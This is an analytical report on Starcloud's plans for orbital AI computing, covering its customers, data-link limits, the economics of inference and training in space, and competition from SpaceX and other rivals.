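Until Starship flies often, Starcloud plans to sell computing to satellite operators and governments, which pay high prices for small amounts of work. After that, it wants to compete with data centers on the ground for general AI inference, a far larger market with far lower prices. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company chose this order because Starship's schedule is uncertain.

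Starcloud had disclosed no revenue as of May 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Starcloud* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies, thought meaningful recurring revenue unlikely before 2027. The evidence of demand so far is a few names and Johnston's descriptions of agreements.

### What customers have agreed to

Johnston said in Reuters' *Starcloud reaches $1.1 billion valuation as AI space race heats up* (2026) that the committed contracts are mainly for other spacecraft, particularly Earth-observation and military satellites, but he gave no names or amounts. He told Sequoia that Starcloud-1 was already running work for military customers, and The Next Web reported in August that US government agencies would use the two Starcloud-2 satellites. In 2025, GeekWire still described the US Space Force as a potential customer, so Starcloud has probably made some progress with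 military customers since then. Its early investors include In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, which looks for technology that intelligence agencies might use.

These contracts are the best evidence of demand, but it is hard to know how much they prove without the amounts. A military office can pay for a short trial and never buy anything more.

Crusoe, which runs AI data centers on the ground, is the clearest commercial customer. Starcloud called it an "early customer" in March. Crusoe will install its cloud software on a Starcloud satellite, sell the computing time to its own users and bill them. It planned to offer a limited amount from early 2027. Because Crusoe is a reseller, its orders will depend on whether its users want a GPU in orbit when they could rent one of Crusoe's on the ground. Neither company seems to have said whether Crusoe promised to buy a minimum amount.

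Starcloud describes Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and Nvidia as partners. According to Reuters, Starcloud-2 will carry AWS Outposts, which are servers that Amazon owns, installs and manages at another company's site. On Earth, the host company pays Amazon for them, so unless Starcloud has negotiated different terms, Amazon is its supplier, as Nvidia is. The Firefly flight to lunar orbit that Boyle reported is meant to carry a Starcloud prototype, and nobody seems to have ordered computing from that prototype.

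Johnston also told Reuters in March that Starcloud was working on binding energy offtake agreements with hyperscalers and would announce them "in the coming months". In an offtake agreement, a buyer agrees to buy a certain amount of power at a set price for years. Power plant developers use these agreements to borrow money for construction, and Starcloud could do the same for satellites. It doesn't appear to have announced an agreement by early December.

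| Customer or partner | What Starcloud has | Public amount |
|---|---|---|
| Military and Earth-observation satellites | Committed contracts, according to Johnston | None |
| Crusoe | Agreement to resell computing from a satellite | None |
| Unnamed energy customer | Letter of intent, usually non-binding | 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, quantity unknown |
| Hyperscalers | Talks about binding offtake agreements | None |
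| Amazon, Google Cloud, Nvidia | Partnerships | None |

The table also ranks the relationships roughly by how much an investor can learn from each. The evidence is weakest for the hyperscalers, which Starcloud needs most for its large constellation.

### Computing for other satellites

Johnston's example of this market is the radar satellite that collects data forty times faster than it can send the data to the ground by radio. He imagines its operator sending 10 terabytes of ocean images by laser to Starcloud, which would search them for a single ship. A ship traveling at 20 knots moves 37 kilometers in an hour, so a navy might pay a lot for a quick answer.

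Turyshev divides orbital computing into three kinds and considers this one the strongest early use. The processing shrinks the data before it reaches the link to the ground, which is usually the bottleneck. The same reasoning applies to discarding cloudy pictures or letting a spacecraft respond to a fault before it next contacts Earth. Turyshev says this computing should be judged by the result's value to the mission per added kilogram and watt, so the price of a data center on the ground hardly matters.

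However, the laser links are slow for the amount of data in Johnston's example. The Starlink terminals that Starcloud ordered run at 25 gigabits per second, so 10 terabytes of images would take 53 minutes to arrive. Johnston expects many customers to connect through the Transport Layer, a network of relay satellites that the US Space Development Agency is building for the military. The agency's standard laser links run at about 2.5 gigabits per second, so the same images would take almost nine hours.

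An operator with a laser terminal could instead send the raw images through a relay network to the ground, where GPUs are cheap, in about the time it takes to send them to Starcloud. Or it could put a small processor on its own satellite and pick out the likely ships before sending anything. Johnston says today's satellites lack the processing power to do this, but an operator who has to redesign a satellite to add a laser could add a better processor too.

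That leaves Starcloud with jobs that are too big for a small processor and too urgent or secret to send through a commercial network on the ground. It could also combine data from several satellites, for example by checking a radar image against a photograph of the same place. Military customers are more likely than commercial ones to need these services, which fits what Johnston has said about his contracts.

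Sacra describes another early market, in which governments and regulated companies store data in orbit, either as a backup that would survive a disaster on Earth or to keep it outside other countries' control. The backup seems more useful than the legal protection. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it, so a European government that stored files with Starcloud would still be dealing with an American company and American law. Each satellite also burns up after about five years, so the customer would have to keep moving the data to new ones.

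### Computing inside a relay network

Turyshev's second kind of orbital computing takes place on satellites that already relay data or provide broadband. Those satellites already have power, lasers, steering and ground stations. Their main business pays for most of that equipment, so adding a computer costs much less than launching a separate satellite for it. Suitable work includes finding the best route for traffic, storing popular files close to users and detecting attacks on the network.

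This market is a poor fit for Starcloud, which plans to rent its connections from the companies that own laser networks. Johnston told Sequoia that Starcloud could build its own once it had a few satellites. But a network that small has long gaps in coverage, and Starcloud would pay for the entire network to support a computing business.

### Renting out space for other companies' chips

The third kind is general computing for users on Earth. Turyshev considers it the hardest to justify because running it in orbit adds little value for these users. Nearly all of Starcloud's 88,000 satellites would serve this market.

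Johnston compares Starcloud to Equinix, a colocation company that rents out space, power and cooling in its data centers to customers who bring their own servers. Starcloud's customers would likewise choose their own chips and sell the computing themselves. Johnston doesn't want to copy Amazon's cloud software, which took 20 years to build. Starcloud's expertise is in building satellites that shed heat and protect chips from radiation.

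Johnston would also rather have customers pay for the chips. Forethought estimates that the computers for one 200-kilowatt satellite cost about $5.1 million. Johnston estimates that the satellite itself costs at most $1 million, and that launching it at $500 per kilogram costs another $1.5 million. Computers for the whole constellation would cost about $450 billion, and Starcloud has raised $450 million, so colocation, in which customers supply their own chips, is close to a necessity.

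Customers bear most of the risk under this model. A company that rents space from Equinix can send a technician to replace a part, and can take its servers away when the contract ends. It can't do either with chips in orbit, which stay there until they burn up. The chips are also poor security for a loan. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against their GPUs, but a lender can't repossess a GPU from a satellite. Customers would probably want a discount for these risks, or a guarantee that Starcloud will compensate them if a satellite fails.

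Johnston acknowledges that nobody will trust Starcloud with their chips until it has shown a few times that the satellites work, so he said it will probably have to act as a cloud provider itself at first. It would then have to buy the chips, which would cost about $256 million for the first full Starship load of 50 satellites, slightly more than the company raised in August.

Starcloud would also earn less per chip from colocation than from renting out its own GPUs. Suppose it collects 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and hosting together. A 200-kilowatt satellite with about 120 GPUs has 1.67 kilowatts for each one, so Starcloud would earn 25 cents per GPU per hour. An H100 on Earth rents for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. Johnston says colocation can have a much higher margin "depending on which way you look at it". That is plausible as a percentage of revenue, but most of the money would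 go to whoever owns the chips.

Demand for AI computing in general is certainly large enough. Nvidia sold nearly 4 million advanced GPUs to hyperscalers in 2025, according to an estimate in Blackridge Research's *Starcloud Raises $170 Million Series A to Build Data Centers in Space*, while the number in orbit was in the dozens. The Next Web reported that Johnston wants to build 100 satellites a week. If they were all Starcloud-3s, a year's output would hold about 620,000 GPUs, or 16% of Nvidia's 2025 sales to hyperscalers. Starcloud could find enough customers for them if computing were cheaper in orbit than on the ground, but otherwise it is very unlikely to. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank invests heavily in data centers on the ground, dismissed orbital ones in June as a bet on the AI race instead of a business.

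### How much data a job can exchange with Earth

Even at the right price, some work can't run in orbit because it needs too much data from the ground. Turyshev measures this by dividing the data a job exchanges with Earth by the energy its computers use. The limit for a satellite depends on its connection:

most data per unit of energy = average speed of the link to Earth ÷ power in use

In his example, a 1-megawatt satellite has a laser that can send 200 gigabits per second to the ground. The average speed is only about 26 gigabits per second because a ground station is in view just 20% of the time, clouds sometimes block the beam, and error correction uses some capacity. With its computers 80% busy, the satellite can exchange at most 14.8 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. A 10-megawatt satellite with the same laser could exchange only a tenth as much data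 per kilowatt-hour.

Starcloud-3's small size helps here. If one of its 25-gigabit lasers had a constant connection through Starlink and its computers used 160 kilowatts, it could transfer at most about 70 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour the computers used.

A text chatbot needs almost none of that. Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, so a kilowatt-hour covers about 4,200 prompts. At a generous 20 kilobytes for each prompt and its answer, that comes to about 0.08 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. If all 88,000 satellites did only this kind of work, they would exchange about 3 terabits per second with the ground. SpaceX designed each of its next-generation Starlinks to send down about 1 terabit per second, so the network could probably handle it.

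Monitoring security cameras would require more data than the connection can carry. If a GPU that draws one kilowatt could follow 50 cameras, each sending 4 megabits per second, it would take in 90 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. Generating a video puts less load on the connection than analyzing one, because the user sends a short request and the satellite returns a single file after a lot of computing.

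The cost of transferring data rules out more work than the limit on capacity does. At Turyshev's example price of about one cent per gigabyte, a customer whose job used the full 70 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour would pay 70 cents per kilowatt-hour for data alone. Starcloud hopes to save its customers about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on electricity, so a job can transfer only a gigabyte or two per kilowatt-hour if the customer is to keep most of that saving.

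Turyshev's short list of suitable work for users on Earth includes large simulations, running the same model with many different settings, and rendering film scenes overnight. These jobs need lots of computing but little data, and they can wait. He considers interactive services that depend on users or storage on Earth poor candidates. Johnston disagrees, and names customer-service voice agents, office work and ChatGPT among the jobs his satellites could do.

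Johnston is probably right about chatbots. Turyshev's objection applies most strongly to services that constantly read large databases, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text. An AI agent that searches company files stored on the ground falls in between, and may have to keep a copy of the files on the satellite.

The delay shouldn't matter much either, though Johnston's figure of less than 50 milliseconds seems optimistic for some users. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes over places where it is early morning or evening. At noon around the equinox, the nearest such satellite is over 5,000 kilometers from a user at 45 degrees north (roughly the latitude of Minneapolis), and light takes about 40 milliseconds to get there and back. For a user on the equator, it takes about 80. Relays and ground equipment add to the delay. But people wait longer than that for a chatbot's first word, and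 Johnston points out that nobody notices a delay of 200 milliseconds on a video call.

### Why inference suits separate satellites

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Thirteen H100s can hold it in memory, with a little room left for users' conversations. A Starcloud-3 with 120 GPUs could hold several copies.

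van Berkel estimates that eight copies of such a model, each answering up to 64 requests at once, would need only a handful of racks. He considers it a reasonable goal to fit the work onto a single satellite with more efficient chips. The satellites then don't need to talk to one another at all, because each answers its own stream of prompts. The speed depends mainly on how quickly the chips can read their own memory, and memory works the same way in orbit as on the ground. He calls the prospects for this kind of inference promising.

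Training is much harder to divide among satellites. In the usual method, every rack holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the text. After each step, all the racks have to exchange and average the changes they have calculated, so that the copies stay identical. A large training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times.

In a data center on Earth, racks connect through a Clos network, which uses several layers of switches to give each rack a fast path to any other. A satellite can only point lasers at a few neighbors, so data has to hop between satellites across a grid. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on Earth, which together use about a gigawatt, with 8,000 satellites of similar power. He considered two possible layouts for the satellites: a flat sheet, with each linked to four neighbors, and a cube, with each linked to six.

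To compare the networks, he cut each one in half on paper and added up how much data could cross the cut every second. He estimated that training a trillion-parameter model takes about 500,000 calculations for each byte that crosses. Multiplying the two gives the fastest training speed each network allows, here in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second):

| Network | Data across the middle per second | Training speed |
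|---|---|---|
| Data center on Earth | 28,800 terabytes | About 2,000 exaflops, limited by the chips |
| Cube of satellites, 100-gigabit lasers | 10 terabytes | 5 exaflops |
| Flat sheet of satellites, 100-gigabit lasers | 2.25 terabytes | 1.1 exaflops |
| Cube of satellites, 10-terabit lasers | 1,000 terabytes | 500 exaflops |

With today's lasers, the satellites would train about 400 to 1,800 times more slowly than the data center, and most of their chips would sit idle. Van Berkel says his model is crude and gives only a rough estimate that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much. The faster lasers that Google has proposed for Project Suncatcher, shown in the last row, would reduce the speed gap to a factor of four in this calculation. However, common methods send the data across the middle several times, and every hop adds a delay. Van Berkel thinks cost-effective training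 of the largest models in orbit isn't credible within two to three years, and looks optimistic even within ten.

Starcloud's satellites would do far worse than his grids. With two lasers each, they could form only a chain or a ring, and only two 25-gigabit links would connect the two halves of a ring. By the same calculation, training would run more than half a million times slower than on Earth. Sending data through Starlink would help, but not nearly enough.

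New training methods could change this more than better lasers would. Researchers at Google DeepMind published an alternative to the constant averaging in 2023, although van Berkel sees no obvious one. The method, DiLoCo, lets groups of chips train separately and compare results about 500 times less often. In van Berkel's model, a 500-fold reduction would be enough to bring the cube of satellites level with the data center. But DeepMind first tested DiLoCo on small models with only a handful of groups, and it is unclear how well it would work with thousands.

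Training can still pass Turyshev's test, because the test limits only data exchanged with Earth. A company could load the training text onto the satellites in advance. The training run would then need very little from the ground, but the links between satellites are still a problem.

The founders' 2024 white paper was about training, and it avoided those links by proposing a single large structure in which cables could connect all the chips. But Johnston told Sequoia that the biggest data center on Earth might use 300 megawatts today and 3 gigawatts by the time anyone could assemble 300 megawatts in orbit. Van Berkel cites a projection that the power used for the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would rise from 300 megawatts to 3 gigawatts in about three years.

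Johnston's switch to inference therefore has a good technical basis, but his forecast that training will fall below 1% of all AI work is much less certain. According to another projection that van Berkel cites, investment in data centers for training will keep growing by 22% a year. Some of that training may suit separate satellites. In reinforcement learning, a common method of improving finished models, much of the computing is inference, used to generate answers for the model to learn from. A satellite could receive a new one-terabyte copy of the model in about five minutes.

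### Whether the first market could support the price

If Starship is very late or launch stays expensive, Starcloud will have only its first market, computing for other satellites and for governments. Johnston says those contracts pay roughly $2,000 per GPU-hour, about a thousand times as much as contracts on Earth. At the power per chip planned for Starcloud-3, an 8-kilowatt Starcloud-2 could run about five GPUs.

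The company's order for laser terminals covers more than 25 spacecraft, which is a clue to its near-term plans. Suppose it flew 25 satellites like Starcloud-2, with 125 GPUs in all. Its yearly revenue would depend on the price and on how much of the time customers booked:

| Price per GPU-hour | Booked 10% of the time | Fully booked |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (10 times the price on Earth) | $2 million | $22 million |
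| $200 (100 times) | $22 million | $219 million |
| $2,000 (1,000 times) | $219 million | $2.2 billion |

At five times revenue, the March valuation of $1.1 billion implies revenue of $220 million a year. Starcloud could reach that with 25 satellites by selling a tenth of their hours at today's price, or all of their hours at a tenth of today's price.

The thousandfold price probably won't last. If one of these satellites costs $10 million to build and launch, each GPU-hour over five years costs about $46. The $10 million is a guess based partly on the $3 million spent on Starcloud-1. A rival with similar satellites could charge $100 per GPU-hour and still make money if it kept them in use. The price is so high now partly because only dozens of advanced GPUs are in orbit and the first customers are paying for an experiment.

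It is also unclear whether satellite operators could spend $220 million a year on processing in orbit. Planet Labs, one of the largest companies in Earth observation, had revenue of $244 million in its 2025 financial year, and commercial operators would spend only a small part of their revenue on this. Governments have much more money. The Space Development Agency alone has a budget of several billion dollars a year. One large military program could support a company of Starcloud's present size, but there is no public evidence that Starcloud has won one.

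Even $220 million a year in revenue would only justify the price the March investors paid, without giving them a return. In the earlier example, a 30% annual return required the company to be worth $18 billion after eight years. At five times revenue, that means $3.6 billion a year, which is more than what 25 fully booked satellites would earn at $2,000 an hour. The first market could keep Starcloud in business and might eventually make it a good defense contractor, but most of the $1.1 billion was a bet on general inference for users on Earth.

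## Whether a start-up can hold its place against SpaceX and other rivals

Starcloud's investors could make little money even if computing becomes cheaper in orbit than on Earth, because other companies could take most of the business. Its largest rival is SpaceX, which also launches Starcloud's satellites and makes their lasers.

### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, to launch up to a million computing satellites, and its purchase of xAI took effect three days later. xAI trains the Grok models and can use huge amounts of computing power itself, while Starcloud has to find outside customers for every satellite. Both events came before the March round, so Benchmark and the other investors knew about this rival when they agreed on a price.

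SpaceX told the FCC that the constellation was a first step toward a civilization that uses the full energy of its sun. An analyst wrote in Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* that announcing this just before an IPO was "classic Musk valuation inflation". Musk did have an IPO to promote, but SpaceX has since designed a satellite and obtained a license, so the plan is now more than a pitch to investors.

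SpaceX revealed the design of the satellite, AI1, in June. It will have 150 kilowatts of power, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), compared with 200 for Starcloud-3. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 meters, about the wingspan of a large airliner. SiliconANGLE reported that mass production could start as soon as the end of 2027.

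In June SpaceX told investors that it would begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". In August Musk said the first would launch earlier, in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Nvidia also expects its first 72-GPU machine to fly with SpaceX in 2027, so one test satellite that year is plausible. SpaceX is much less likely to launch a large number before 2029, because that would require frequent Starship flights.

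Musk has also forecast that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. He said so in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and again when he announced the merger. This would have to happen between early 2028 and early 2029, almost as soon as SpaceX's first satellites reached orbit. Johnston, who has every reason to be optimistic, told GeekWire he expected it to take three to five years.

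### What SpaceX told its own investors

SpaceX described its plans more cautiously in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on June 1 before selling shares. It eventually wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, on satellites with more than 100 kilowatts per ton. That would take about a million tons of hardware and thousands of flights each year. Starcloud's whole constellation would have less than a fifth of those 100 gigawatts.

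The document also contains warnings. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* reported that SpaceX wrote in an earlier, confidential draft that its orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", three months after Musk called the idea a "no-brainer". Lawyers put warnings like this into every prospectus, so it isn't strong evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the idea.

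SpaceX also warned more specifically that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". With less reuse, it could still launch early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. SpaceX knows Starship's costs better than anyone, and it doesn't have to pay another company's profit margin on launches. If it needs both stages to be reusable, Starcloud almost certainly does too.

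SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less, which is within the range of independent break-even estimates. But that goal is for SpaceX's own cost, and the price Starcloud pays for launches could be higher.

SpaceX also says the current Starship, V3, should carry 100 tons when both stages are reused. That is enough for only 33 Starcloud-3 satellites instead of 50. SpaceX is designing later versions to carry twice as much.

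SpaceX told investors that nobody had ever "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute", although Starcloud-1, which SpaceX itself launched, had run an H100 in orbit months earlier. SpaceX may have meant computing on a much larger scale. The document that makes this claim also lists an article by Johnston among its sources of market and industry data.

SpaceX can also afford far more mistakes than Starcloud can. It expected to raise about $75 billion by selling new shares, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that it had $100 billion in cash and securities by August. Starcloud has raised $450 million since it was founded. SpaceX's AI business spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings in the first three months of 2026, or about $450 million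 every five days.

### SpaceX's lower costs

Johnston admits that SpaceX will have lower costs than Starcloud because it owns the rocket. He told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud will still have lower costs than every hyperscaler, because the hyperscalers will be running data centers on the ground.

Figures from earlier sections give a rough idea of the gap. Suppose a Starship flight costs SpaceX $93 per kilogram (Forethought's estimate for early full reuse) and SpaceX charges Starcloud $270 per kilogram, about the most Starcloud could afford. Suppose both companies also build equally good satellites, at 15 kilograms per kilowatt.

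| Cost per kilowatt | Starcloud | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $25,600 | $25,600 |
| Satellite | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Launch | $4,050 | $1,400 |
| Total | $34,650 | $32,000 |

SpaceX's total cost is only 8% lower than Starcloud's, because the computers cost so much more than everything else. A customer with a good reason to avoid SpaceX might accept that difference. But Starcloud wants its customers to buy the computers, so it would compete on the satellite and the launch, where SpaceX's costs are 29% lower. SpaceX could profit from hosting at a price that would leave Starcloud with a loss.

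SpaceX could also earn money by launching Starcloud's satellites, about $2,650 per kilowatt at these prices. It would earn the same amount by launching its own satellites instead and charging customers what Starcloud charges, because its costs are lower by that amount. So when flights are scarce, SpaceX has no reason to offer Starcloud a launch price that leaves it any profit. Starcloud can avoid this only by building cheaper satellites than SpaceX or by finding customers who will pay it more than they would pay SpaceX.

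SpaceX could widen the gap by making its own chips, which it plans to do with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab. If that made its computers 10% cheaper, SpaceX would save another $2,560 per kilowatt, nearly as much as it saves on launch. But Terafab is far from certain, because SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework, and neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project.

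### Whether SpaceX will keep its satellites for itself

Johnston expects SpaceX to use its orbital computers mainly for Grok, Tesla and its other businesses. He grants that it may sell cloud computing to outsiders, but doesn't think it will rent out satellites for other companies' chips, as Starcloud plans to do.

The part about SpaceX's own work already looks doubtful. In May SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs on the ground to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Each monthly payment is nearly three times the total Starcloud has raised. SpaceX told investors it expects to sign more contracts like this. Fortune (2026) reported that by August, new cloud contracts had brought SpaceX's AI business to its first positive adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before several large costs.

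If SpaceX sells spare computing on the ground, it will probably do the same in orbit. *SpaceX could capture orbital compute*, a note by the research firm Sacra, describes the further risk that SpaceX could offer launch, satellites, networking and computing as one package before Starcloud has proved its costs. Governments and large companies often standardize on the first complete system they can use.

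Johnston has a stronger argument about the chips. SpaceX's first satellites will carry Nvidia's machine, and SpaceX hopes to use its own chips later. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, and a satellite built for Nvidia's or SpaceX's hardware would be of little use for those chips. Starcloud's open design could suit them. But SpaceX could offer the same service if customers want it, and companies that can design chips can also afford to hire satellite engineers.

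### Whether SpaceX will keep launching a rival

Johnston cites SpaceX's launches for OneWeb and Amazon as evidence that it will treat Starcloud fairly. He also credits SpaceX's rideshare flights with making Starcloud possible.

OneWeb's satellite network survived competition with SpaceX, but its early shareholders lost nearly everything. The company launched its first satellites in February 2019, three months before SpaceX launched its first large batch of Starlinks, and it depended on other companies' rockets. It had raised more than $3 billion by March 2020, when its main backer, SoftBank, stopped providing money. OneWeb went bankrupt, and the British government and the Indian group Bharti bought it for $1 billion. SpaceX, though a rival, later launched OneWeb satellites after the company lost access to Russian rockets. The network now serves mostly businesses and governments.

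SpaceX has also warned outside customers that they may have to wait. In its prospectus, the company said it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over other customers and further government contracts, according to a story on the website of the radio station WDEZ. In the same story, one satellite executive said that if the AI market is anywhere near SpaceX's projections, the cost of not using its flights for data centers is "just immense".

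Competition law gives Starcloud some protection. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and it told investors that its lead in launch could draw more scrutiny from regulators. Refusing to launch a small competitor's satellites would give regulators an obvious case against it. SpaceX could avoid this by selling Starcloud a few flights a year at a high price, which would let the company survive but not grow.

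### Whether hyperscalers want a neutral supplier

Most importantly, Johnston argues that once the hyperscalers decide they need computing in orbit, they could pay Musk for capacity, build satellites themselves, or work with whichever independent company is most advanced. He thinks OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft are unlikely to pay Musk.

According to Tech Times, both Google and Anthropic were renting ground-based computing from SpaceX by June. Companies short of capacity seem willing to buy it from a competitor. But either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Customers on those terms could move to Starcloud if it could offer computing at that scale.

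Amazon is a better example for Johnston. It opposed SpaceX's application for a million satellites, as did the satellite operator Viasat, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon also has servers booked on Starcloud-2. But it is building its own broadband constellation, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns Blue Origin, so it has other ways to get computers into orbit.

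Starcloud isn't very neutral either, because a hyperscaler that chose it to avoid SpaceX would still depend on SpaceX's rocket, laser terminals and, for most traffic, Starlink. SpaceX could learn how fast the customer was growing from the number of flights Starcloud bought, and could slow that growth by selling Starcloud fewer. To be a real alternative, Starcloud would need a second rocket and a second relay network. Amazon and Kepler, a Canadian company, are building networks it might use, but no other rocket is close to the price it needs.

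### Whether Starcloud is furthest along

Johnston told Sequoia that by the time hyperscalers look for a partner, Starcloud will be "by far the most advanced" in hardware and engineers. Starcloud did fly the first H100, an achievement for a company of its size.

Starcloud's lead may not last through 2027. It plans to launch two satellites that year with perhaps five GPUs each, while a single SpaceX satellite with Nvidia's new machine would carry 72. SpaceX also has long experience with the other parts of a satellite. It had about 9,600 Starlinks in orbit in March 2026, linked by lasers, and says they work 99.9% of the time on average. Both companies still have to prove that they can cool a single satellite at high power, 150 kilowatts for SpaceX and 200 for Starcloud.

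Starcloud could still be the most advanced company that a hyperscaler can buy or hire, but other companies want that position too. The satellite maker Muon Space plans a flat-packing data center satellite called Condor-Ultra, sized to fill Starship's cargo space, according to Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans ‘Starship-Class’ Orbital Data Center* (2026). Starcloud also depends on Starship, so a delay to the rocket would hold up both companies.

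### How the other rivals are spending their money

Google treats orbital computing as research. In Project Suncatcher, it plans to launch two prototype satellites in 2027 with Planet Labs, the Earth-observation company. In the long-term design, satellites would fly a few hundred meters apart or less, close enough for very fast laser links. Johnston told Sequoia that paying Planet for a demonstration suggests Google isn't "moving particularly aggressively". He is right about the pace, since Google's parent company said in February that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly all of it on Earth. But a company with that budget can wait for its test results and then build quickly. Google has also owned part of SpaceX since 2015, so it will profit if SpaceX wins.

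In March 2026, Blue Origin asked the FCC for permission to launch 51,600 computing satellites for Project Sunrise. Applying costs far less than building a constellation, so the application shows interest more than commitment. Bezos said in October 2025 that giant data centers in space were ten to twenty years away, a slower forecast than Musk's. Blue Origin matters to Starcloud mainly because it owns a large rocket, New Glenn. It could become Starcloud's second launch provider, or it could keep New Glenn's flights for its own satellites, as SpaceX may do with Starship's.

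Unlike Starcloud, Cowboy Space plans to build its own rocket, because it doesn't expect to be able to buy enough flights. It raised $275 million in 2026 to do so. The company appears to be Aetherflux under a new name. Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the trading app Robinhood, started Aetherflux in 2024 to collect solar power in space and beam it to Earth, an idea that Starcloud's founders considered and dropped. If Cowboy Space succeeds, it won't have to pay SpaceX's margin. But large rockets usually cost more than $275 million to develop, and the company has to succeed at building both the rocket and the data center.

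Kepler is much closer to a working business. In January 2026 it launched ten relay satellites carrying about 40 of Nvidia's Orin processors, which are designed for robots and cars. Together, the processors have roughly the peak computing power of three H100s. Kepler's main product is moving other companies' data by laser, so revenue from the computers only has to cover their own extra cost. Axiom Space, which is building a commercial space station, put its first two data center units on Kepler's satellites. Axiom also tested a small computer on the International Space Station in 2025. It raised $350 million in February, but mostly for its station and spacesuits. Both companies compete with Starcloud for edge workloads, but neither seems to be planning gigawatt-scale data centers.

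China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had satellites in orbit before Starcloud did. The company ADA Space and the state-backed research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 in May 2025 and plan about 2,800. Together, the 12 can perform about five quadrillion operations a second, probably equal to two or three H100s. They process data from their own sensors and share results by laser. American and Chinese customers are unlikely to use each other's satellites, so the project takes little business from Starcloud. It may even help Starcloud by giving American officials who want to stay ahead of China another reason to buy from an American company. Newsweek reported that FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the SpaceX license as a step in America's leadership.

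Here is how the projects compared in December 2026:

| Project | Computing hardware flown | Planned | Launched by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One satellite with five GPUs | Two satellites in 2027, up to 88,000 later | SpaceX | $450 million raised |
| SpaceX | No AI1 satellite yet | First in 2027 or 2028, up to one million later | Itself | $100 billion in cash and securities in August |
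| Google | None in Suncatcher | Two prototypes in 2027 | New Glenn, for at least one launch | Google's own, amount not public |
| Blue Origin | None in Project Sunrise | Up to 51,600 satellites | Itself | Mostly Bezos's, amount not public |
| Cowboy Space | No known data center satellite | 20,000 satellites | Itself, from late 2028 at the earliest | $275 million in its 2026 round |
| Kepler | At least ten relay satellites with small processors | A larger relay network | SpaceX | More than $200 million raised |
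| Axiom | One computer on the space station, two units on Kepler satellites | More units | SpaceX | $350 million in its February round, mostly for other work |
| Three-Body | At least 12 satellites | About 2,800 satellites | Chinese Long March rockets | State-backed, amount not public |

Most of the computing hardware in orbit is small and does edge work. The enormous projects are all still plans. Among the companies with the largest plans, only Starcloud neither owns a rocket nor is building one.

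### Whether rivals make the case stronger

This list can reasonably encourage Starcloud's supporters, since several groups of good engineers have looked at the same physics and found no reason to stop. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached their views separately, but some of it rests on the same repeated claims. SpaceX told its investors that solar panels in space produce "more than five times" the energy of panels on Earth, which is also the founders' figure, and it used Johnston's article as a source. Starcloud's investors, in turn, treat SpaceX's interest as a sign that the idea works.

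The rivals' spending is better evidence of their commitment to orbital computing than their forecasts are, and most of that money still goes to data centers on Earth. Musk expects SpaceX's computing to reach as much as 10 gigawatts by late 2027, Axios reported, and almost none of that could be in orbit. SpaceX spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025 alone, but it also needs the rocket for Starlink and moon missions. Google is paying for an orbital test. So far, the large companies are preparing for orbital computing without building fewer data centers on Earth.

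A rival's entry can help Starcloud's investors if it raises the chance that orbital computing works enough to offset any fall in Starcloud's chance of keeping a valuable share of the market. An investor who thought orbital computing had a 30% chance of working, and that Starcloud then had a 50% chance of keeping such a share, would multiply the two to get an overall chance of 15%. If SpaceX's plans persuaded this investor to raise the first chance to 40%, the second could fall to 37.5% before Starcloud's shares became a worse bet.

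By that test, SpaceX has probably hurt the investor case for Starcloud more than it has helped since March. The Starship catch in November made cheap launches more likely, which helps everyone on the list. But in the same months SpaceX raised tens of billions of dollars, designed a competing satellite, got its license and arranged to fly Nvidia's largest space computer. Those steps help Starcloud much less than they help SpaceX. Google's and Blue Origin's plans are a milder threat and could even lead to a sale.

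### How investors could get their money back

Starcloud could reward the March investors without beating SpaceX. In the earlier example, they needed the company to be worth $18 billion after eight years, which would take $3.6 billion in annual revenue at a valuation of five times revenue. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and hosting, Starcloud would need about 2.7 gigawatts of capacity, or 13,700 satellites, to earn that much. If SpaceX ever launched 100 gigawatts a year, Starcloud's entire fleet would equal less than 3% of one year's launches.

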